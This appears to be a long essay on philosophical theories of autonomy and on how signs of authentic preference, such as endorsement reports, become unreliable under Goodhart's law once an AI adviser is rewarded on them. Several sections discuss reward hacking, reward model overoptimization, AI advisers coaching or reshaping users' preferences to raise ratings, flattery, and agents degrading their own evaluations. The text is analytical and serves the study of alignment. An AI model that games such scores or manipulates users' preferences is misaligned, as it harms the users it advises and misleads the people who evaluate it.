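# Observable criteria of autonomy and how they fail when they become targets

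## What would show that a preference is a person's own?

People have personal autonomy, or self-government, to the extent that they live by their own motives and reasons rather than ones somebody else has planted or distorted. Philosophers have argued in earnest since the early 1970s about what makes a motive someone's own. Doctors, courts and software companies face the question in practice because they have to decide which stated wishes to act on and cannot observe a person's motives directly. They rely on signs, such as whether the person says they approve of what they want, gives sensible reasons for it, or still wants it a month later. This becomes a problem when a party that can influence the person is also rewarded, whether with money, approval or a training reward, according to those same signs.

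Suppose a hospital pharmacist has talked with an AI adviser most evenings for seven months, at first about a bad rota and then about work in general. She now wants to leave pharmacy and train as a teacher. When her brother asks whether she is glad to have this wish, she says yes. She explains that she likes talking patients through their medicines more than dispensing them, and that the drop in pay is smaller than she had assumed. She gave the same answer in March and in June. Her brother remembers how proud she was to qualify, and he is not sure whether the wish is hers or the adviser's. Her answers do little to settle his doubt, because her approval, her reasons and her steadiness all came out of conversations with the adviser. This does not prove that the adviser did anything wrong. A patient friend might have had the same conversations with her, and few people would say that the friend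 had taken over her preferences.

### Preference, autonomy and authenticity

Someone prefers one option to another when they rank it higher, all things considered. The pharmacist can prefer teaching to pharmacy even on days when she enjoys her work. Preferences also differ in depth. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), a proposal for governing how AI systems change what people want, distinguishes short-term wants, practical goals, longer commitments that belong to a person's identity, and abstract values. If the pharmacist wants both to escape night shifts (a short-term want) and to be someone who teaches (a matter of identity), evidence that one of these preferences is her own is not evidence about the other.

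John Christman's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003) sorts the conditions that theorists place on autonomy into two families. Competency conditions concern abilities, such as rational thought, self-control and freedom from systematic self-deception. Authenticity conditions require that a person's motives in some sense belong to her. Christman also separates the autonomy of a whole person from autonomy with respect to a single motive. An addicted smoker, for example, may govern her life well in general but have no control over her smoking. The brother's question concerns a single motive, since he accepts that his sister is a competent adult but doubts that this wish is her own.

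Christman distinguishes basic autonomy, which any plausible account must grant to most adults, from an ideal that few people, if any, may reach. The distinction affects how strict a test of autonomy should be, because autonomy protects people from others who would overrule them for their own good. If most people's choice of career would fail a test, the test is too strict to decide whose choices to respect, even if it describes the ideal well.

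A preference is authentic if it is the person's own in the sense that a given theory of autonomy requires. An observable criterion is a sign that someone can record and use to judge whether a preference is authentic. These criteria differ from one theory of autonomy to another. The influencer is the person, institution or AI system that can change both the preference and the signs others use to judge it.

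### Four theories and the signs they suggest

The hierarchical theory came first. Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do something, from second-order desires, which are desires to have a certain desire. He cared most about a kind of second-order desire he called a second-order volition. Sider's *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* glosses this as wanting something to be your will, where your will is the desire that succeeds in producing action. One of Frankfurt's characters is an addict who wants the drug but also wants that desire not to move him to act. In a passage quoted on a Pomona College lecture page, Frankfurt allows that this addict can meaningfully say that a force other than his own moves him to take the drug. The "wanton", by contrast, has conflicting desires and no preference about which one moves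 him to act. Gerald Dworkin developed a similar view in the same decade. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, he stressed the ability to ask whether one identifies with a desire or would rather override it, and he described a person's higher-order preferences as their "true self".

If higher-order approval makes a desire one's own, the obvious evidence is an endorsement report, a person's statement or rating that they approve of a preference, a choice or an influence. The wording of the question matters because, as Christman points out, to "identify with" a desire can mean either acknowledging that one has it or approving of it. A pharmacist who answers "yes, that's me" could mean either. People acknowledge addictions and imposed habits as part of themselves, so acknowledgement is weak evidence that a desire is their own. They also disapprove of plenty of traits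 that are fully theirs, so a lack of approval doesn't show that a trait isn't their own.

There is also a regress. If a desire needs the support of a higher desire, the higher desire seems to need support as well. Gary Watson objected that ending the series without a reason is arbitrary. Frankfurt later answered that the series can end in a wholehearted commitment, which the person makes without reservation and with no felt reason to keep deliberating. He argued that a person who has resolved an inner division has not stopped arbitrarily, even if they have judged wrongly.

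Procedural theories locate autonomy in a process of critical reflection and place no limits on what the person ends up wanting. Christman's 1991 version is also historical: whether a desire is autonomous depends on how the person came to have it. He designed it for cases that trouble Frankfurt's account, such as a hypnotist who installs both a desire and the person's second-order approval of it. *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Christman 2020) states the requirement that endorsement must not take place under conditions that effectively prevent reflection. Alfred Mele defends a related view. The corresponding observable is a deliberation trace, a record of the reasons and steps by which a person reached a preference. For the pharmacist, this might be seven months of chat logs or her own account of how she changed her mind.

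The historical theory also has hard cases. One person may freely decide to give up their autonomy. Another may approve of a desire but resent being forced into it, as when an adult is glad to love the piano but still angry about the lessons. In both cases, an observer could have a complete trace and still not know what to conclude.

Coherence-based theories hold that a preference is a person's own when it fits with the rest of who they are. Laura Ekstrom uses "preference" more narrowly than economists do, to mean a desire that the person, on reflection, holds to be good. She counts a preference as authorized when it coheres with the person's character, which consists of the beliefs and preferences they have endorsed on reflection and their ability to reshape them. Michael Bratman gives long-range plans the same unifying role. Both views make it seem informative to test whether a person's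 preferences are consistent with each other, across framings or over time.

The main objection is that people can govern themselves while acting out of character. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), Sarah Buss and Andrea Westlund point out that a person can decide for herself to abandon her plans, or even to reject the values behind them. The pharmacist's brother relies on a rough consistency check when he recalls her pride in qualifying, but if the objection is right, her break with the past is only weak evidence that her preference isn't her own. Edwina Barvosa-Carter adds that ambivalence is unavoidable in much decision-making, especially for people who have inherited conflicting traditions. Inconsistent answers may therefore be an accurate report of a person's ambivalence.

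Substantive theories add a requirement about values. Some of their defenders hold that nobody can autonomously choose to be enslaved. Susan Wolf requires "normative competency", the capacity to tell right from wrong. Paul Benson at first held a similar view and later proposed a weaker condition, that people must trust and respect themselves and regard themselves as worthy to act. An observer applying these theories would look at what the person has chosen, who had power over them, what alternatives they had, and whether they trusted their own judgement. These facts are often easier to check than a state of mind, but the tests are not neutral about values. Clinicians who treat a possibly anorexic patient's aversion to food as a sign of impaired autonomy are judging the patient partly by what the patient values, and critics fear that such tests will protect only the ways of life that the tester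 already accepts. Strong versions are also hard to satisfy. Buss and Westlund argue against the related idea that self-government requires sensitivity to the real reasons for and against an act, using the example of Othello, who is badly wrong about Desdemona but still governs his own actions.

### Two gaps between a sign and autonomy

Two gaps separate a recorded sign from a verdict on autonomy. The reporting gap is between the sign and the inner state it is supposed to indicate, and the authenticity gap is between that inner state and autonomy itself.

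People sometimes misreport their own states for familiar reasons. They say they are happy with a decision because they want the conversation to end, or because regret is embarrassing. They also misreport without meaning to. Critics of Frankfurt's approach observe that what people conclude on reflection is often a rationalization, and Buss and Westlund note that if autonomy requires reasoning, a person can be mistaken about whether they are reasoning at all. Someone can make that mistake and still produce a fluent record of deliberation. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing the posts people saw shifted the emotion they expressed. Expressed emotion is only a sign of feeling, so the result leaves open how far anyone's feelings moved.

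A deeper problem is that there may be no settled preference to report. Kanwal and Tran draw on decades of decision research in which people seem to assemble their preferences while answering. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the matching death rate, although the odds are the same. Their stated preferences also depend on whether they are asked to choose, rate or put a price on the options. If so, asking "are you glad you want this?" can help produce the gladness that the person then reports. Some reports may still be useful, because the classic framing results concern choices that people meet for the first time on a page, and a wish that someone has lived with for months may well be firmer. But the pharmacist has spent those months answering her adviser's questions, so she has had many occasions to construct an answer.

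Philosophers disagree about the authenticity gap. Suppose she accurately reports that she endorses her wish wholeheartedly. On what Buss and Westlund call a strict coherentist view, the wish is then her own. They place Frankfurt in the coherentist family. On the strict view, neither the origin nor the content of her higher-order attitudes matters, and an addict with no objection to her addiction governs herself even if she could not resist the drug. Since endorsement constitutes autonomy on this view, an accurate endorsement report leaves nothing more to find out, and only the reporting gap exists.

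Opponents object that a brainwashed person could pass every test of her present condition. If someone manipulated her brain so that she endorsed a given motive, and even made her endorsements respond to reasons, the manipulator would still seem to govern her. The argument is strongest when it compares her with an unmanipulated twin in exactly the same present state. The objection has led some philosophers to add conditions about how an endorsement came about. They then have to say which influences spoil a person's reasoning and which merely inform it, and Buss and Westlund think this is very difficult to do without assuming the notion of autonomy that the theory was meant to explain. The dispute is partly between present-state criteria, which depend only on how the person is now, and historical criteria, which depend on how the preference was formed.

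| Theory | Sign it suggests | What must hold besides, if the sign is accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical (strict version) | Endorsement report | Nothing |
| Procedural and historical | Deliberation trace | The process left the person able to reflect, and nobody manipulated it |
| Coherence-based | Consistency check | The preference fits the person's character or plans, and not merely their other answers |
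| Substantive | Content and conditions of choice | The person has the required moral capacity or self-respect |

These rows simplify the theories. Dworkin, for example, held that self-rule requires independence from manipulation as well as endorsement. Incompatibilists take a fifth position, that nobody governs a motive fully determined by causes outside their control. If determinism is true, this view rules out everyone's preferences, so it can't distinguish the pharmacist's wish from anyone else's.

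Two versions of her story show how much depends on the choice of theory. In one, the adviser has taught her which answers bring a conversation to a pleasant close, and she says she endorses a wish that she privately doubts. Every theory in the table can count her statement as a false sign. In the other, the adviser has spent seven months praising each remark against pharmacy and not following up on the rest, and she now endorses the wish without reservation. A strict coherentist would not object to the result, but might well object to the adviser's conduct. Christman would ask whether she could still reflect during those months. Benson, on his later view, would ask whether she still trusts her own judgement. A better questionnaire will not settle this disagreement, since all three could accept the same answers as accurate. An institution that does not want to base its decisions on one theory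 of autonomy has to watch for a gap between what people say and what they endorse, and for a gap between what they endorse and what is their own.

### How a sign becomes a target

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, gave his name to the general worry about signs that people use for control. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the quantity of money to help control inflation. Each country picked the measure of money that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it", meaning pressure for the purpose of control. In his own account, which a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018),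 he calls the remark a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation rather than deeper analysis.

The popular form is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's blunter wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It appeared in *'Improving ratings'*, her 1997 article on the auditing of British universities, and drew on the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin. One of her examples was the upper-second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less an employer can learn from it about any of them.

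The slogan turns Goodhart's remark about a tendency in statistical relationships into a flat rule about measures. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) write that the failure occurs when people have used a metric to improve a system so far that further optimization is ineffective or harmful, which means that optimizing the metric may help at first. In this vocabulary, a proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing one cares about, and proxy failure is the point at which raising the proxy further no longer helps that thing, or harms it. An endorsement report is a proxy for an authentic preference whenever someone uses it to decide whether the preference is authentic.

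A criterion becomes a target when someone who can affect the result gains or loses by it, or when a selection process favours whatever scores well. Measurement alone is not enough. The pharmacist's brother can ask her every week whether she is happy with her plan without making her answer a target, as long as nobody who can affect the answer gains or loses by it.

Training is the clearest case of selection. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect people's evaluations of an AI system's outputs, build a model that predicts those evaluations, and adjust the system to produce outputs that the model scores highly. If the evaluations include statements such as "this helped me work out what I want", endorsement has become a training reward. The system can influence people without intending to, because the adjustment favours whatever raises the score. Kanwal and Tran describe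 the resulting loop, in which the system becomes part of the process that generates the signals it is supposed to optimize.

An approval metric has a similar effect inside an organization. A company might test two versions of an adviser and keep the one whose users more often say, three months later, that they stand by their decisions. Even if neither version learns from its users, the company's choice favors whatever produces that answer. Competition between companies strengthens the effect. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* argues that any proxy measure in a competitive social system becomes a target for the competitors. On this argument, a firm that measured approval only to learn about its users would still come under pressure to raise it.

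Legal and professional tests of autonomy can also become targets. The Belmont Report, which set out American guidelines for research on human subjects in 1979, relies on informed consent to protect participants' autonomy. Needing consent to proceed usually gives researchers a reason to explain the study properly, but it can also give them a reason to explain it in whatever way gets participants to sign.

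Kanwal and Tran would build some of these signs into the design of AI systems, and their formalism makes the difficulty precise. They write a person's preferences at time $t$ as a state $\theta_t$, which changes partly in response to what the system does. Their condition of reflective endorsement admits a way of acting only if

$$D_{\text{refl}}(\tau;\theta_T) \le \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$$

Here $\tau$ is the whole course of the interaction, $\theta_T$ is the person's preference state at the end of it, $D_{\text{refl}}$ measures how dissatisfied the person would be with $\tau$ when judging from $\theta_T$, and $\varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$ is the most dissatisfaction the designers will tolerate. A system can meet the condition either by giving the pharmacist seven months that she has good reason to approve of or by changing $\theta_T$ until she approves of the seven months she got. To distinguish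 between these two cases, Kanwal and Tran have to rely on the other conditions they add, which include bounds on manipulation and on how far a system may shift someone's preferences.

The same holds for a plain satisfaction score. An adviser under pressure to raise the pharmacist's endorsement can help her find out what she wants, get her to report approval she does not feel, or lead her to feel it. All three raise the score by the same amount. Whether the third is a failure depends on the theory of autonomy one started with.

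## Why does a test of autonomy weaken when it becomes a target?

A test of autonomy is informative when authentic preferences pass it more often than other preferences do. When a doctor asks a patient whether she stands by her refusal of surgery, her answer could be her own or a relative's. A yes is informative only if patients whose refusal is their own say yes more often than patients who are repeating a relative's view. A party that benefits from yes answers can shrink that difference, sometimes without meaning to. How much it shrinks depends on what the party can change and on optimization pressure, which is how hard and how widely the party searches for ways to raise a score.

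### Four ways a proxy parts from its goal

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms. One of them, regressional Goodhart, requires only an imperfect measure. In their simplest model, the metric $M$ is the goal $G$ plus random noise, so anyone who selects for a high $M$ also selects for high noise. Suppose a careers service has one place on a retraining course and gives it to the applicant who rates her approval of her own plan highest. Her rating reflects how far she endorses the plan, but also her mood and how readily she gives high ratings. The winner probably does endorse her plan strongly, but she was probably also in a good mood, so her endorsement is likely weaker than her rating suggests, even though nobody has cheated. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing basketball players by height alone, and treats it as the easiest variant to correct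 because a careful statistician can discount high scores.

The size of the damage depends on how the measure's errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which over-optimizing the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that large, rare errors make the problem worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow the error to depend on the goal. If both follow a bell curve and the goal varies more than the error, stricter selection keeps raising the expected goal, even though the correlation between score and goal among those selected falls towards zero. For example, with a goal variance of 4 and an independent error variance of 1, people who score above a very high threshold $m$ have an expected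 true value of about $0.8m$. But if extreme errors are much more common than extreme values of the goal, and the largest errors occur where the goal is lowest, selection pushes the expected goal to its minimum. An influencer that works hardest on the preferences most likely to fail a test would tend to produce the largest errors where the goal is lowest.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship holds over the ordinary range but breaks down at the extremes. Among people who fill in a monthly questionnaire unaided, those who give steadier answers may well have thought harder about what they want. But someone who gives the same answer in the same words for twelve months has more likely memorized it, so a service that selects for the steadiest answers will collect people who recite. Manheim and Garrabrant trace such failures either to a rule fitted to too few cases or to a different process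 at the extremes. Discounting high scores by a fixed amount doesn't help much, because nobody can tell from data in the ordinary range where the relationship breaks down.

Selection alone can produce regressional and extremal failures. Causal Goodhart begins when whoever uses the metric intervenes and thereby changes its relationship to the goal. Suppose a counselling service notices that clients with goals of their own write long journal entries, because reflective people tend both to have such goals and to write at length. If the manager sets a minimum length, clients write more but don't reflect more. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes the same structure for language models: if longer answers are better only because informative answers run long, a system optimized for length produces longer answers that are no better. The service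 could instead train its clients to reflect, which might do them good, but once everyone reflects about equally, journal length no longer helps identify whose goals are their own. The service could also intervene on a link between the goal and the sign. If people with goals of their own are usually at ease talking about them, and ease makes people say yes confidently when asked whether their goals are their own, putting every client at ease will produce confident yeses even from clients whose goals are not their own.

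A recent AI experiment shows how easily a sign of autonomy can be imitated when it consists of reasons. In *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, Wahi (2026) found that one change to a system's prompt raised its score for "rationale alignment" from 23.1% to 80.0%. The score rose because the system mimicked vocabulary, and it identified defects no more precisely than before.

Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own aims. Suppose a regulator licenses AI advisers whose users do well on an autonomy questionnaire, and one adviser's owner also sells training courses. The owner can steer users towards wanting those courses in a way that also produces excellent questionnaire answers. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the agent ties its own goal to the error in the regulator's metric, so when the regulator selects for high scores, it also selects for the agent's goal.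 They connect this case with Campbell's law, according to which using an indicator for social decisions invites people to corrupt it.

Incentive payments can cause a problem known as the cobra effect. British authorities in colonial India supposedly offered a bounty for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. A programme that pays advisers for every goal a client endorses has the same weakness, since an adviser can give the client new goals that are easy to endorse.

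### Two routes to the same score

The causal and adversarial variants matter most here because an influencer acts on the person the test examines. It can raise the score by making the person more autonomous. The pharmacist's adviser could give her reliable figures on teachers' pay, put her in touch with two people who left the profession, and encourage her to set the question aside for two weeks. It can also raise the score directly, by rehearsing her answers with her or asking for a rating at the end of a pleasant evening. Praise that leaves her wholeheartedly glad of her wish could count as either route, depending again on the theory of autonomy. If the adviser is trained only on the score, it will come to use whichever route raises the score more for the same effort.

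Causal influence diagrams make the incentive precise, using arrows that run from a system's actions, through the state of the world, to its reward. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, use an earlier theorem that a diagram allows an incentive to control a variable if and only if a path of arrows leads from the action through that variable to the reward. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) applies the idea to a system that earns reward for clicks. What the system shows people influences their opinions, and their opinions influence what they click, so the system has an incentive to control opinions. For example, a more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict. If the reward is an endorsement score instead, one path runs from the adviser's words through the pharmacist's preference to her rating,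 and another runs from its words to her rating without changing what she wants. The designers want the adviser to earn reward only by making her preference more authentic, but a rating alone doesn't block the other paths.

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a good reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately acting on it. A user's preferences are one of their main examples. They also suggest that some delicate things, such as political beliefs, may be fairly stable under influence that isn't meant to change them, but they offer no measurements to support this hypothesis. If it is right, a test of autonomy could work well among people who talk all day to systems with no incentive to affect the result, then fail once a system has one.

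"Whichever is cheaper" needs some qualification, because an adviser may also have picked up part of the aim behind the score. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model this case by adapting Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 analysis of employees who neglect the parts of a job that are hard to measure. An agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities. Quality $i$ has a true importance $w_i$, and if the evaluation covers it, a reward weight $r_i$. The agent behaves as if the weights were

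$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases}\lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers } i\\ (1-\lambda)w_i & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

where $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the evaluation, rather than the real aim, drives the agent's behaviour. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a quality that nobody scores counts for half of what it should. An adviser like this would still do some honest work on whether the pharmacist reached her view independently, but too little of it. The model also explains flattery. If raters can't easily tell an unwelcome truth from a welcome falsehood, the reward gives too much weight to pleasing them.

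Wang and Huang call this shifting of effort the Goodhart regime. In what they call the Campbell regime, the agent also spends effort on making its work harder to assess. They conjecture that an agent moves from the first regime to the second above some threshold of capability, where degrading the evaluation gains it more than further honest work would. They acknowledge that their argument for the threshold is incomplete. The experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* can't settle it either, because Gao, Schulman and Hilton thought their models too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately and warned against extrapolating to stronger ones. The conjecture matters for tests of autonomy because institutions usually respond to a gamed questionnaire by writing a better one, and above the threshold a capable adviser might degrade the new questionnaire faster than the institution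 could improve it.

### A thousand preferences

Suppose 700 out of 1,000 preferences are authentic, and a test passes 80% of those and 20% of the rest. Then 560 authentic and 60 inauthentic preferences pass. That makes 620 passes, of which 90% are authentic. In general, if a share $\pi$ of preferences is authentic, and the test passes a share $a$ of the authentic ones and $b$ of the others, the authentic share of the passes is

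$$\frac{a\pi}{a\pi + b(1-\pi)}$$

Now an influencer coaches everyone until 98% of both kinds pass. With $a = b$ the formula reduces to $\pi$, so the institution learns nothing from a pass. If the influencer also replaces people's preferences until only 400 are authentic, the number of passes stays the same. For comparison, the last row of the table shows an influencer that can raise the score only by making preferences authentic.

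| What the influencer does | Authentic preferences | Passes | Authentic share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 700 | 620 | 90% |
| Gets 98% of both kinds to pass | 700 | 980 | 70% |
| Does the same and replaces preferences | 400 | 980 | 40% |
| Can only make preferences authentic | 950 | 770 | 99% |

An institution that compares advisers by their pass rates will prefer either of the coaches to the honest adviser, by 980 passes to 770. Even if coaching cost as much as making preferences authentic, it would raise the pass rate more. Making an inauthentic preference authentic raises its chance of passing from 20% to 80%, while coaching raises it to 98%. Once everyone has been coached, the score no longer depends on whether a preference is authentic, so an adviser with another reason to replace authentic preferences, such as courses to sell, loses no points by doing so.

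The coaching also stops failure from being evidence that a preference is inauthentic. At first 380 preferences fail, and 37% of them are authentic, so a failure is a reasonable ground for a closer look. After the coaching only 20 fail, and 70% of those are authentic, the same share as in the whole group.

Coaching can slightly improve the test if it widens the gap between the pass rates of authentic and inauthentic preferences. Some people with authentic preferences fail because they are shy or inarticulate. If an adviser helped only them, raising the pass rate for authentic preferences to 98% and leaving the rate for the others at 20%, 746 would pass and 92% of those would be authentic. An adviser that can't tell the two kinds of preference apart, or has no reason to, will close the gap.

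The figures are invented, and no institution could fill in the column of authentic preferences, since it uses the test to identify them. It sees only the passes. If somebody had measured the 80% pass rate before anyone had a reason to game the test, the institution could notice that 980 passes is too many, because even 1,000 authentic preferences would yield only about 800. It still would not know whether the extra passes came from coaching or from honest help with self-expression.

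### What happens to the features a score leaves out

In the example, an influencer destroys authentic preferences without being penalized. A further argument is that a score can give an influencer a reason to deplete whatever the score leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the world as a list of desirable features that compete for limited resources. True utility depends on all of them, but people can include only some in the proxy that a machine maximizes. In one illustration, the designers of a recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. True utility rises, levels off and then falls. The same happens with every other pair of features.

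Their first theorem is that if optimization settles on a final state, every feature the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value there. For the proof, suppose an omitted feature were still above its minimum. The machine could lower it a little, which would free some resources without changing the proxy, and use those resources on a feature that the proxy includes. The proxy would then rise, so it could not have been at its maximum.

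Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a 2026 philosophy paper, gives an example with two features that carries over to autonomy. Let $x$ be how firmly someone endorses her preference and $y$ how far she formed it independently of the influencer. True value is $x + y$, neither feature can fall below 0, and resources limit them by

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20$$

so that each further unit of either costs twice as much as the last. The best possible state has both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Suppose the person starts at $(3, 3)$, with a total of 6, and the influencer maximizes $x$ alone. If it first uses up the spare resources, $x$ rises to about 3.58 while $y$ stays at 3, and true value climbs to 6.58. From then on every gain in endorsement comes at the expense of independence. At $(4, 2)$ the total is back to 6. The process ends at about $(4.25, 0)$ with a total of 4.25, so the last quarter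 of a point of endorsement has cost two whole points of independence.

The argument holds only if endorsement and independence compete for something. They plausibly compete for time in an evening's conversation, because an adviser that spends longer on reasons to stay in pharmacy has less time for enthusiasm about teaching. But the two can also support each other, since someone who has tested her plan against good objections may endorse it more firmly afterwards. Wang and Huang conclude that such overlap reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it, as long as some unmeasured quality doesn't fully follow the measured ones. The argument also holds only if $y$ matters. If a strict coherentist is right, true value is just $x$, and an influencer that maximizes accurately measured endorsement is doing what it should.

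Minimizing an unmentioned feature need not be bad overall. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that the outcome of their first theorem "may not even be suboptimal", and they add a condition, which Neth calls Compactness, that for any level of utility, the states that reach that level and satisfy the resource constraint form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, continuing to move in one direction must eventually exhaust the resources or bring utility below that level. They prove that this condition holds exactly when optimizing any incomplete proxy would push true utility below any given level, provided some unmentioned feature can fall far enough.

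Neth finds that condition both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the feature may be unable to fall far enough to make the person worse off. Starting from $(2, 2)$ in the example, the influencer still ends at $(4.25, 0)$, but true value rises from 4 to 4.25 because independence could fall by only two points. Compactness holds even though the person is better off. The condition is too strong because it rules out every utility function with a lower limit. For example, $x + y$ can be mapped onto a scale from 0 to 1 without changing the ranking of states. Compactness then fails, although the influencer still moves the person to the same end state.

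Neth proposes two conditions in its place. Minimal Balance requires that every feasible state that maximizes true utility has at least one unmentioned feature above its minimum. Given the first theorem, a state that maximizes the proxy then can't also maximize true utility. Actual Balance requires that some unmentioned feature is now above its minimum, and that every feasible state with this feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. If so, optimizing the proxy eventually makes things worse than they were.

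For someone at $(3, 3)$, Actual Balance holds, since no state without any independence is worth more than 4.25. At $(2, 2)$ it fails, although Minimal Balance still holds. So the case against targeting endorsement is weaker for people whose preferences already depend little on their own thinking than for people who decide fairly independently, because the target endangers the independence they have. Actual Balance is an assumption about people, and anyone who uses the argument has to defend it case by case.

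Adding a question about independence to the questionnaire might not help. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study proxies that include every feature people care about but trade them off at the wrong rates. A state is efficient if no feature can rise without another falling. If an efficient state is bad by people's own standards, some proxy of this kind leads to it. Cross and colleagues prove only that such proxies exist, not how likely they are. Neth's example suggests that the errors may have to be large to lead to a bad state. If the score counts endorsement twice as heavily as independence, the influencer stops at about $(3.74, 2.74)$, where true value is 6.47, close to the best possible. At four to one, true value is the same as at $(3, 3)$, and independence drops to zero only at nineteen to one. In this example, a crude measure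 of independence does much better than none if the influencer can't fake it.

### How much optimization is too much?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem and Neth's conditions describe where optimization ends up but not how quickly it gets there, and an adviser whose users rate it twice a year may never get close. Neth accepts that optimizing a proxy can make things better in the short run. The model also leaves out other influences on the person. The pharmacist's brother, colleagues or bank statement may keep her independence above zero whatever the adviser does.

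Experiments with language models support the idea that mild optimization helps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as a stand-in for people's true judgements and had it compare up to 300,000 pairs of answers. Much smaller models learned from those comparisons and served as the proxy. The true reward rose with optimization and then stopped improving, at a point that depended on how much data lay behind the proxy. In the matching theory, the gain $\Delta$ over the starting system obeys

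$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards, $K$ is how far optimization may move the system from its original behaviour, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, more optimization can't raise this limit and may do damage. More data helps, but slowly. Doubling the gain that the data can support takes roughly the fourth power of the number of comparisons, so a thousand would have to become a trillion.

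In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) show that true reward characteristically rises and then declines under a broad class of methods that generate several answers and pick one by its proxy score. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* summarizes their analysis, true reward can also improve steadily, decline immediately, or decline and then recover under the right conditions. Selecting on an imperfect proxy can also be safe. If everyone overstates their endorsement by the same amount, for example, the ranking stays correct.

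These results come from settings more favorable than the pharmacist's. The 70-billion-parameter judge has fixed standards that no answer can change, so the system under test can raise its score only by finding answers that the proxy rates highly. An adviser, however, can change a person's standards. It still seems reasonable to expect early gains when an adviser first learns from its users' ratings, since it will drop habits that annoy people and follow up on what they find useful. How long the gains last depends on when influencing the ratings directly becomes easier than improving further. If it is easier from the start, true value may fall at once, a possibility that Neth's Actual Balance does not rule out.

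### Is there a true preference to depart from?

The argument so far depends on a preference being either authentic or not, regardless of the test results. Charlie Steiner challenges a similar assumption about human values in *Goodhart: Endgame*, the last in a sequence of posts called "Reducing Goodhart". Steiner argues that even exact knowledge of a person's brain would leave room for different inferences about what that person wants, so a method for teaching human values to AI systems should not start by looking for one set of "True Values". If there are none, it is hard to say what a proxy departs from. The same objection applies to autonomy. An observer of the pharmacist has to decide which of her statements count, what to do when they conflict, and how to extend them to a classroom she has never stood in. Different decisions may yield different preferences, and nothing in her brain determines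 which are correct.

Giving her a separate set of preferences for each situation, and preferences about which situations to be in, only partly saves the old picture. It would account for a wish to teach that is strong in the evening and faint at work. But people also contradict themselves within a single situation, and an influencer often chooses the situation in which it asks.

A better answer is that even in the best case, where true values exist, Goodhart's law says that proxies for them fail under pressure. If true values don't exist, the designers lose the goal they hoped to reach, and the proxy is no safer. The weakness of this answer is that, without a standard, the 70% and 40% in the numerical example no longer measure anything, and one can't say how far a score has drifted.

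Neth's conditions require less of a standard than that. Compactness requires a utility function that is fixed except for its zero point and unit. Actual Balance requires only an ordering of states, which may be incomplete, and Minimal Balance requires only a set of best states. To apply Actual Balance to the pharmacist, one has to judge whether her present condition is better than every attainable condition in which her own independent thinking plays no part in her preference. People who could never agree on a number for her autonomy might agree on that judgment, although strict coherentists, who give independence no weight, would not.

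The numerical example also doesn't need a single truth about autonomy, because it can be worked through separately for each theory. Coached answers that people don't believe weaken the test on all four theories, but a strict coherentist may see no loss in the 300 replaced preferences if people wholeheartedly endorse the new ones.

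## Does a person's endorsement still count when someone has worked to obtain it?

Endorsement is the easiest sign of autonomy to collect, because it takes only one question or one button. It also seems to let the person decide whether their own preference is autonomous. Governments appeal to endorsement when they steer citizens' choices, and software companies train products on it. In both cases, the party that needs the approval can also influence it. For a strict coherentist, this is a problem only if people's answers are inaccurate. On the other theories, even a sincere yes may be more the result of that influence than of the person's own judgment.

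### Better off, as judged by themselves

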